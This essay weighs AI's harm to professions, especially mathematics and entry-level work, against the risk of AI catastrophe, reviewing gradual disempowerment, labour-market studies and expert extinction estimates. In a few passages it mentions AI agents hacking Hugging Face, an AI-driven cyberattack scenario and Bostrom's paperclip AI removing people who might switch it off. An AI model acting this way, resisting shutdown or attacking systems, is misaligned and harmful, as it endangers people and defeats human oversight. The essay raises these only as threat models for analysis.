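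Kulveit and colleagues expect *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which people stop developing a skill because they think AI will soon have it. This is one way their argument applies to mathematicians. For example, a student who expects machines to prove every theorem chooses another subject, and her university then cuts a post. Ten years later, only a machine can check a difficult calculation. Expecting AI to replace people can therefore help make it happen before AI is good enough to replace them by itself.

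Rising wages may also give a false sense of security. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Wages then collapse before the last tasks are automated. A government that waited for wages to fall before acting could have very little time left.

### Sudden catastrophes and accumulating ones

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that ordinary harms can contribute to an existential catastrophe. Most writers on existential risk imagine a *decisive* catastrophe, a sudden event such as a superintelligent system seizing control. She adds an *accumulative* one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

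Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

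Job losses contribute less to this catastrophe than to gradual disempowerment. They make people poorer and angrier, so society copes badly with the blackout. But if everyone in the story had kept their job, the attack would still have cut off the power, and the distrust and surveillance would have remained. Protecting employment would make this catastrophe less likely, but far from impossible.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local problem can become global within weeks, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Her scenario is therefore a more convincing example of catastrophic risk than of existential risk, and she allows for this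 weaker reading.

She concludes that studying social and existential risks separately is a mistake, and that safety researchers should give as much attention to how social harms compound as to superintelligence. Even if ordinary harms sometimes compound, whether they deserve equal attention depends on how likely each route to catastrophe is.

### Would votes, property or protest be enough?

One objection to gradual disempowerment is that people without jobs can still vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while mattering less and less. Politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones, and a government that no longer needed its citizens would lose less by ignoring them. It could also use AI to predict protests and break them up.

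Pensioners are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the workers around them are their children and expect to retire one day. Norway may be a better example for the optimists. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their history can't show what would happen if nobody did. But it suggests that a country with strong institutions may keep them when easy money arrives.

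People might also keep their influence by owning property. If every citizen held shares in AI companies, profits could replace wages and companies would still compete for people's business. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off but doubt it would keep them in charge, because owners who insisted on making decisions themselves would lose money to owners who left the decisions to AI. Property also depends on a government that enforces it, and governments have seized property before.

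A government could instead tax AI companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues think this would shift the problem, because citizens who once paid for the government would now depend on it for their income. The government would gain power over them as they lost some of their power over it. This is a good reason to worry about payments that ministers can cancel, but a weaker reason to oppose giving people shares they own outright.

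The remaining objection is that people would notice and fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process down. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. The mathematicians' appeals are a small example of people hesitating to accept what a technology makes possible.

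Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who resists will lose out to competitors who don't. This is persuasive about a single company but less so about governments, which have sometimes restrained competition by changing the rules for everybody. Jedlička doesn't find resistance wholly comforting, though, because he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off severe social conflict before the technology arrives.

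These objections show that people can avoid disempowerment, which proponents of the argument don't deny, but not that they will. The argument's weakest point may be its assumption that AI will replace nearly all human work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls people who expect demand for labour to collapse within a few years "the alarmed", and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Even that would leave most people in work and most governments dependent on them.

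### Mathematicians as witnesses

The third connection is mathematicians' role as independent witnesses, which doesn't depend on lost work causing anything. Green calls on them in this role because people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype from the companies. The signatories of the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* are harder to dismiss this way because they have no significant ties to those companies.

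Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, and they know how many able people had tried and failed to find one. They can also test any model that is on sale. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that companies used to declare themselves medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but that he can now "push a button on GPT 5.6" and get perfect scores himself.

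Avigad's account is useful because he had been cautious. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), the slides for a November talk, he recalls telling audiences as recently as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. The files OpenAI released in October covered 372 problems and included at least a partial computer-checkable proof for 235 of them.

When a company gets a result from a model it hasn't released, outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed, how much computing power the successful one used, or how much the staff helped. A correct proof shows that the system can produce one, but not how easily.

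It is harder to say how far skill in mathematics predicts dangerous abilities. A model that can follow a long argument without a mistake may also be better at planning a cyberattack. But mathematics is unusually easy to train on, since a model can learn from millions of automatically checked attempts. Hacking attempts can also be checked automatically, because a break-in either works or fails. Testing a virus design is slower, since somebody has to make the virus in a laboratory and wait to see what it does. Progress in mathematics should therefore predict progress in cyberattacks better than progress in biological weapons.

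A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will soon help amateurs make a deadly virus. She believes that, if so, progress in mathematics like this year's was 90 per cent likely. If she thinks such progress was only 30 per cent likely otherwise, she should now raise her estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43 per cent.

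If she thinks the result was 75 per cent likely anyway, because proofs are so easy to train on, she should raise her estimate only to 23 per cent. Ministers who see the same theorems could therefore reasonably differ widely in how worried they become.

The kind of system also affects how much we can infer about hacking from success in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, but it had built both for mathematics, so their success was little evidence of an ability to hack. When a general model does even better, that is stronger evidence, because people can use the same model for other things.

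Where direct evidence of AI's abilities exists, it is better than inference from mathematical results. Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, mentions about 700 AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That attack is direct evidence that AI can hack. Mathematics is still a useful measure of how quickly general reasoning is improving, and it doesn't depend on AI companies' claims.

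None of this makes harm to mathematicians part of the risk to humanity. They would be equally good witnesses to the pace of AI if they had all kept their jobs and loved the new proofs, and undoing the harm to them would not remove the risk.

### Do people need experts in order to stay in charge?

Loh (2026) offers a way to make protecting professions part of protecting humanity. *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* responds to economists such as Gans who told mathematicians to adapt. Loh thinks every profession that wants to remain under human leadership should publicly adopt the principle that humans should help humanity flourish. He concedes that without it, people would be optional in any field where AI did everything better.

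Loh then observes that no vastly more capable species has ever let a less capable one decide its future, so people who want to keep control can't expect AI to give it to them. Older software followed instructions that people had written and could read, but nobody can read a modern model that way. So wherever AI could do serious damage, from banking to drinking water, a person who understands the field must supervise it. There are far more of these places than experts to staff them, so Loh expects AI to create more skilled jobs than people can fill. Companies will have to slow down until there are enough supervisors, or disasters will force them to.

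The observation about species is weaker than it sounds, because humans are the only species so far ahead of the rest, which leaves little more than one case to go on. Humans also weren't designed by another animal, as AI is designed by us. Loh quotes the one good example that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gives of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. But the rest of Loh's argument can hold without the observation, since people can be wary of handing over control without a general rule that the more intelligent side always ends up in charge.

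His prediction about jobs is more doubtful. A hospital can need more nurses and still not hire them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human supervision to lose business to those that don't, and they doubt that people could keep up with the speed and volume of AI's work anyway. The supervisory jobs Loh predicts may therefore appear only if laws require them. Waiting for a disaster to create the demand is risky, because that disaster could be the catastrophe the supervisors were meant to prevent.

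He argues more convincingly that if students no longer learn by working through modest problems, society will lose people who could have caught a dangerous mistake. Avigad also thinks we need mathematics to use AI safely and keep control of our decisions, and Barak argues on the blog Windows on Theory that an educated society will matter more as AI grows more powerful. All three are mathematicians or computer scientists and have an interest in the conclusion, but similar reasoning applies outside their fields. Airlines, for example, have reason to keep training pilots who can fly without the autopilot.

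This supports a smaller claim than Loh's. It gives society a reason to keep some experts in fields where mistakes are dangerous, though not necessarily as many as it has now. It gives society less reason to keep translators of novels. A mathematician who spent her days checking a machine's proofs would keep her salary but lose much of what Baker's colleagues value in their work.

Even for safety, experts may not be the most effective protection. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than better theory from mathematicians, especially in the short term. Tsimerman wants mathematicians to help because he thinks the danger calls for everyone's help.

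### Where the connections break

A catastrophe could come without any job losses beforehand. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, it could spread in a year of full employment. The kind of decisive catastrophe that Bostrom imagined, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips removes the people who might switch it off, could also happen in such a year. A government that had protected every profession would be no safer from either, and it couldn't use unemployment figures to see them coming.

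A profession can also disappear without endangering anyone else. For more than three centuries, "computer" was a job title. In the 1960s NASA still relied on people such as Katherine Johnson to do calculations for its space missions, as Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* recounts. Machines then took over the work, and today NASA employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it had human computers in the 1960s. Some human computers may have suffered, but humanity lost no control over its future, because machines took over only one task and people still had plenty of others to do.

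The hardest case is a safe AI that never harms anybody, cures diseases, and does all paid work better than people can. Every profession would be gone, and the medallists would have lost what they wanted to protect. Whether humanity had also suffered a catastrophe would depend on what "safe" meant. If it meant only that each system obeyed its user, gradual disempowerment could still happen, with obedient machines serving companies and governments that no longer needed anyone else. If it meant that ordinary people could still change the laws, take back decisions and switch the systems off, the end of all professions would be an enormous occupational harm but not an existential catastrophe.

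## What is known about the losses to occupations

People who defend professions often argue that the harm to professions is happening now, whereas an AI catastrophe is only a prediction. If they are right, this strengthens their case. The government in the earlier example was certain to save 20,000 careers, which made that measure worth as much as saving 4,000 lives. With only a one-in-ten chance of saving them, it would have been worth 400. So it matters which losses have already happened, how many people they have affected, and whether AI caused them.

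### What young mathematicians report

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics and neighbouring fields, who don't have the permanent posts held by most of the mathematicians who made headlines that year. The three researchers, all graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began with a questionnaire for their own department, then ran a longer one online from 17 September to 8 October. Colleagues at other universities forwarded it to departmental mailing lists, and it also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. It drew 268 replies from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85 per cent came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs.

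The replies were gloomy. The result that most struck Brandenberger and colleagues was that 69.9 per cent thought themselves less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had been a couple of months before. The commentator Alberto Romero thinks this is what a dying field looks like. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives these figures from the survey's charts:

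| Subject of the question | Gloomier answer | More cheerful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job (one that can become permanent) | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 per cent, or about 20 people, had decided to.

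The students also asked about the future that Etingof and Gerovitch recommend, in which mathematicians spend more time interpreting AI output. More than half of respondents would not want a career in which this was the main creative work, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart: a survey from MIT's mathematics department"). One respondent doubted that anyone would fund such work on a large scale, and suspected the idea appeals mainly to people who already have tenure.

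This seems odd because, when asked what they liked best about mathematics, respondents most often chose understanding a field deeply and creating or enjoying beauty, with solving problems third. People who value understanding might be expected to welcome a job that consists of it. One respondent explained the difficulty by comparing an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. The respondent could walk across and trust every plank, but had never touched the rock in the valley below and didn't know why the bridge had to stand there. If this is typical, young mathematicians want to reach understanding through their own work, and reading a machine's solution would not replace that.

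Some of the written answers describe losses that have already happened:

- A research group showed a visiting student a problem that they had agreed to tackle without much help from AI. Afterwards the visitor sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof.
- One respondent's collaborators had to abandon papers because someone using AI had published the same results.
- Another had been stuck for several weeks, because a paper written entirely by AI was relevant to the project and none of its human authors could explain it.
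- Several professors had handed one young researcher AI-generated proofs to check, which felt like a demotion from collaborator to "machine checker".
- Some had stopped discussing unfinished work, or listing open problems at the end of their papers, for fear that someone would give the problems to a model.

There are financial costs too. Of the respondents who used a paid subscription, 62 per cent paid for it themselves. DeepTech reports that about 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, or $2,400 a year from a student's stipend. Many did so because they feared falling behind.

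Other respondents welcomed the help. One got stuck much less often, another could check a paper's argument without waiting for a supervisor, and a third hoped AI would end a culture that forces people to publish too much. Some who benefited were also worried. One researcher was getting more done than ever but had become much more pessimistic, expecting AI to take over the remaining tasks within a year or two.

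Not all young mathematicians put their own profession first. One compared worrying about it to a dinosaur worrying that the meteor's shadow would spoil a trip to the beach. Another found it hard to care whether mathematics would be rewarding in ten years while wondering whether anyone would be alive to do it. Brandenberger and colleagues found that AI's effects beyond mathematics were among the few worries that enthusiasts and opponents of AI in mathematics shared.

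### How far to trust the survey

Brandenberger and colleagues say that they did not set out to collect rigorous data. Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it, and those who were upset had more reason to fill it in. If people whose prospects had worsened were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, a true share of 44 per cent would have produced the 70 per cent in the results. More replies would not have corrected this bias if the students had recruited respondents in the same way.

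The sample is also a small part of the profession. American universities award about 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, according to *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026). If each takes at least five years, the United States alone has at least 10,000 doctoral students in these fields, but fewer than 230 graduate students responded worldwide.

The form went online nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, when people were still upset. They may have calmed down since, but they may equally have become more upset after OpenAI released its 700 files on 6 October, by which time almost everyone had replied.

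Finally, the mathematicians were not asked to explain their answers about staying in academia. Young scientists' plans can change abruptly for reasons other than AI. For *Before the Exodus?* (2026), Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 young biomedical researchers soon after the American government disrupted research funding in early 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to remain in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. Mathematicians depend on some of the same funders, so funding may explain some of their pessimism, but probably not all of it, since 81 per cent of the mathematicians had considered changing their plans specifically because of AI.

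The survey shows that a couple of hundred young mathematicians have lost confidence in their careers, and that some have lost papers and projects. It doesn't show what share of the profession feels the same or how many will leave. Some will. *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) is by an anonymous doctoral student who has decided to leave after finishing the degree. The student is "heartbroken" because they believe the profession is becoming unrecognisable, not because they are worried about job security. Employment statistics would miss this loss if the student found a well-paid job elsewhere.

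### Doctoral places and university posts

If AI were shrinking the mathematics profession, universities would be training and hiring fewer mathematicians. The clearest case so far is Dartmouth College, where mathematics professors learned in November 2026 that the college would admit no doctoral students in the subject for 2027–28 and would not read the applications it had already received. Sun Tao (2026), in *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* ("'Shocked': a leading university suspends doctoral admissions in mathematics"), reports that the programme usually takes seven to nine people a year. That is less than half a per cent of the mathematics doctorates American universities award. Current students will keep their funding.

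The college's official reason was a review of the department. An anonymous mathematics professor there blamed weaker federal support for theoretical research and the administration's change of strategy. The professor also thought that AI had made the traditional doctorate harder to justify, and put the cost of each one at half a million dollars or more over five years. An administrator who already wanted to save that money might find AI a convenient argument, so it is hard to say whether the college would have decided differently without AI.

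George Washington University also suspended its mathematics doctorate for a year, along with four other programmes, because of financial pressure. It plans to offer funded places again for autumn 2027. Fifty-five research universities told the Association of American Universities that they had admitted 15 per cent fewer doctoral students across all subjects for autumn 2026 than the year before. Universities made most of those offers in the spring, months before Navier–Stokes, so AI's successes in mathematics that summer and autumn can't be the reason for the drop.

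Hiring figures would be a better test of whether mathematicians are losing work. American universities advertise most academic posts in the autumn and fill them over the winter and spring, so the first hiring season since Navier–Stokes is still under way.

### Young workers in the United States

Economists have much better data on other occupations. The best-known American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and since extended to June 2026. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

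The economists ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and divided them into five groups. Software development and customer service are examples of highly exposed work. They then compared the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with the number in the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young people fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Dividing one by the other gives

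0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81,

so young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

Employment in the exposed jobs fell by 11 per cent, mostly because firms hired fewer people rather than because they dismissed more. The gap therefore does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. It may also count some people twice. A graduate who becomes an electrician because she cannot find work as a programmer lowers the figure for exposed jobs and raises the figure for the others. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent, though employment grew in every older group.

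Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Pay did not diverge the way employment did.

The study of ADP's records does not claim that AI caused the losses, and it lists some facts that complicate that explanation. Employment in more and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap shrinks after adjusting for how much education each occupation requires, which could mean that the market for graduates was weak for some other reason. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

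Other evidence suggests that AI is also contributing to the fall in entry-level employment. The fall is concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them do the task better. The fall persists when technology firms or computing jobs are excluded. Some critics have blamed higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that these affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring suffered so much more. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

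### Workers who use AI in Denmark

A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), looks far more reassuring. In late 2024, working with the national statistics office, the researchers got answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, programmers and teachers. They could link each worker's answers to official records of their pay and hours.

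This let them compare people who had taken up chatbots with similar people in the same occupations who had not. They measured how much each group's pay had changed since before chatbots arrived, then subtracted the non-users' change from the users'. If users' pay had risen by 8 per cent and non-users' by 5 per cent, the estimated effect would have been 3 percentage points. They found almost no effect. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction on pay or hours, even for people who used chatbots every day.

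Work had changed more than pay. Where employers encouraged chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new kinds of task, such as checking what the AI produced. Most people who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to raise the average.

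Humlum and Vestergaard also checked the American finding in Denmark. Young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations there too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut back on young workers any more than others. If firms were replacing young workers with chatbots, one would expect the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use to have made the largest cuts.

### Why the two studies differ

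The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compare different groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. Humlum and Vestergaard look within exposed occupations, comparing workers who use AI with those who don't, and employers who are keen on it with those who are reluctant.

Suppose every firm that employs customer service staff hires 10 per cent fewer young people because it expects AI to do the work soon. Firms that already have chatbots and firms that don't would cut back equally, so the Danish method would miss the effect entirely, while the American method would find the full 10 per cent.

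Now suppose these firms stopped hiring because they had taken on too many people during the pandemic, not because of AI. The Danish method would again show no effect, this time correctly. The American method would still show a fall of 10 per cent in exposed jobs, which might lead readers to blame AI.

The economists observed a gap between occupations but none between firms, which fits both explanations, AI and the overhiring of 2021. Two findings support the AI explanation. The fall is concentrated in work that people hand over to AI, and the gap has kept widening, though the effects of overhiring should have faded by 2026. However, the result is weaker after allowing for education, which supports the overhiring explanation. On balance, AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has shown how large a part.

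The Danish records also end earlier, in December 2024, when companies mostly had chatbots that answered questions. The American records run to June 2026, when companies could buy systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A null result from 2024 is good evidence that early chatbots had little effect on pay, but poor evidence about the systems companies can use now.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

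Newspapers more often quote a simpler figure from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which counted 208,000 AI-related layoffs at American companies between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI.

A company's explanation is weak evidence of what caused a layoff. An executive who has lost customers would rather tell investors that the firm is becoming more efficient, and one who is replacing staff with AI may prefer not to say so in public. Companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI that doesn't do those jobs. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the roles, the money for them was going to AI. AI is in one sense still the cause of such a layoff, but a ban on using AI for the worker's tasks would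 not have prevented it.

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI is an unreliable measure of how many jobs it replaces. In monthly figures from Challenger's firm, employers cited AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. The count fell by 97 per cent with no comparable fall in AI's ability to replace people. A few large announcements, or a change in what companies find it useful to say, can move the count far more than any change in the technology.

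The count can also be too low, because it leaves out jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers were losing out through slower hiring. In June, Goldman instead used a model to estimate the net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries AI affects. This estimate is more useful than a count of announcements because Goldman tried to work out what would have happened without AI, but it depends on the model's assumptions.

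Goldman's economists see the damage mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that in August they still described it as limited to "a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, a Goldman memo had added finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

Goldman also finds that workers aged 35 and over suffer most when they lose a job to AI, and that finding another takes about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. This is consistent with the American payroll study, in which only the young fell behind, because the young can suffer from not being hired in the first place. Older workers are less likely to lose a job but find it harder to replace, as the earlier studies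 of displaced workers would lead us to expect.

AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their usual trend. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because Goldman calculated the two numbers differently and the building work ends when the data centre opens. More construction jobs would also do little to help a graphic designer who lost work.

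Overall employment in the United States has not collapsed, but hiring is weak. Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000. The lack of mass layoffs may be less reassuring than it sounds. Joseph Briggs of Goldman, whose forecast the article describes, says companies have historically delayed layoffs due to automation until recessions. If they do so again, the losses will come suddenly, when other work is hardest to find.

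### Which harms are certain, and how large they are

The evidence supports some of these harms much better than others, and they differ enormously in size.

| Harm | How many people | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Young mathematicians doubt that they will stay | About 186 of the 266 who answered, and an unknown number of others | Certain for those who answered |
| Dartmouth cancels a year's doctoral places in mathematics | 7 to 9 | Certain, though AI's part in the decision is not |
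| Exposed occupations employ fewer young people | Up to 190 jobs for every 1,000 that would otherwise exist, in ADP's sample | The gap is certain, and AI is a likely cause |
| Companies lay off staff and name AI as the reason | 208,000 in the United States since May 2023 | The announcements are certain, but the cause often isn't |
| AI displaces workers throughout the economy | About 15 million in the United States | A forecast |
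| Research mathematics ends as a human career | At most about 250,000 people worldwide | A fear |

PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports Goldman's figure of 15 million, a little over 9 per cent of American jobs. The 208,000 layoffs come to about one American job in 800. The 250,000 is a guess at how many living people have a doctorate in mathematics. Saunders considers it plausible but doubts that anyone has counted. Many of those people left research long ago.

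The harm to professions is therefore only partly present and certain. In mathematics, the certain losses are of confidence, training and some people's work, and they have not yet shown up as lost jobs. The best-documented loss of employment is among young people in exposed occupations, which supports the earlier suggestion that a freelance translator or a junior programmer may have a stronger claim to help than a professor.

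Job losses in the millions are still a prediction, as is catastrophe. Someone who gives Goldman's forecast a one-in-five chance of coming true should expect 3 million displaced workers, more than fourteen times as many as companies have so far laid off citing AI. That is a good reason to prepare for mass unemployment before it happens. But anyone who accepts this reasoning can't dismiss the risk of extinction merely because it hasn't happened yet, and has to ask how probable it is.

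## What is known about the chance of catastrophe

Every estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is a judgement, because there are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity from which to calculate a rate. Some judgements are better informed than others, and since 2026 there has been some direct evidence of how powerful AI systems behave when something goes wrong.

### What a 10 per cent chance means

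An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. Someone who gives human extinction a 10 per cent chance is instead describing how confident she is. She expects it about as strongly as she would expect to draw the only black ball from a bag of ten. Although we can't check that estimate, we can check how accurate her past predictions were. If she has made hundreds of predictions at 10 per cent and about a tenth of them came true, she deserves more trust than someone who has never tracked their predictions.

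Our survival so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. A 10 per cent chance over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, if the risk is spread evenly. Even if the risk had been that high since ChatGPT came out in 2022, humanity would have had a 96 per cent chance of surviving those four years.

The simplest way to estimate the chance of catastrophe is to ask people, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The paper also cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the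 existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

### What researchers and forecasters have estimated

Grace and colleagues ran their survey in autumn 2023. They heard from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, or 15 per cent of those they contacted. Some of these researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in answer to one of three questions:

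| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the group asked only about loss of control gave the higher median. This suggests that many people chose a round number that felt worrying enough, and that we shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

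The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. If nine people say 1 per cent and one says 90 per cent, the median is 1 per cent but the mean is almost 10 per cent. A government that trusted all ten equally should use the mean to calculate expected value, but it might prefer the median if it suspected the tenth person of exaggerating.

In answer to a separate question, 68 per cent of the researchers said good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

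The researchers were also poor at predicting AI's progress in mathematics. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution after three years. The researchers therefore expected AI to advance much more slowly than it has, leaving more time to make it safe, though their error doesn't show whether the 5 per cent estimate was too low.

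People who study AI may know little about forecasting, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, brought specialists together with *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes how the 169 participants made estimates over several stages, explained them, and tried to persuade each other. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent.

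Months of argument barely brought the two groups together. The organisers then tried again with people chosen for their disagreement. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics and the worried began about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe and narrowed the gap by roughly one point. They were closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years, with a median of 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the worried. Much of the dispute seems to be about how soon the harm would come and whether humanity could recover.

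It is hard to know which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting elections and wars, where they could learn from similar cases, but nothing similar to superhuman AI exists. The specialists know more about the technology, but people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers.

Later surveys have not settled the matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. Its survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. They might worry more if they read more about it, or it may be mostly worried people who do the reading. In 2026, people attending a Harvard event on existential risk from AI gave a mean estimate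 of 50.5 per cent before it began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but people who are not worried about extinction seldom attend such events.

### Where the "10 per cent" warning came from

The estimate that most shaped the debate in September 2026 came from a social media post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. When Luckhurst attributes the 10 per cent warning to AI executives, she links to a BBC report about him.

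On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right and that people at Anthropic earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger gave his own estimate of the chance: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

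Retellings have turned "more than 10 per cent" into "10 per cent" and one researcher's personal view into a warning from executives. They also tend to omit that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves (Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026).

Several prominent people have estimated the chance of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk at up to 20 per cent, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, at 25 per cent. But Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Averaging the estimates would be misleading because they don't all refer to the same outcome.

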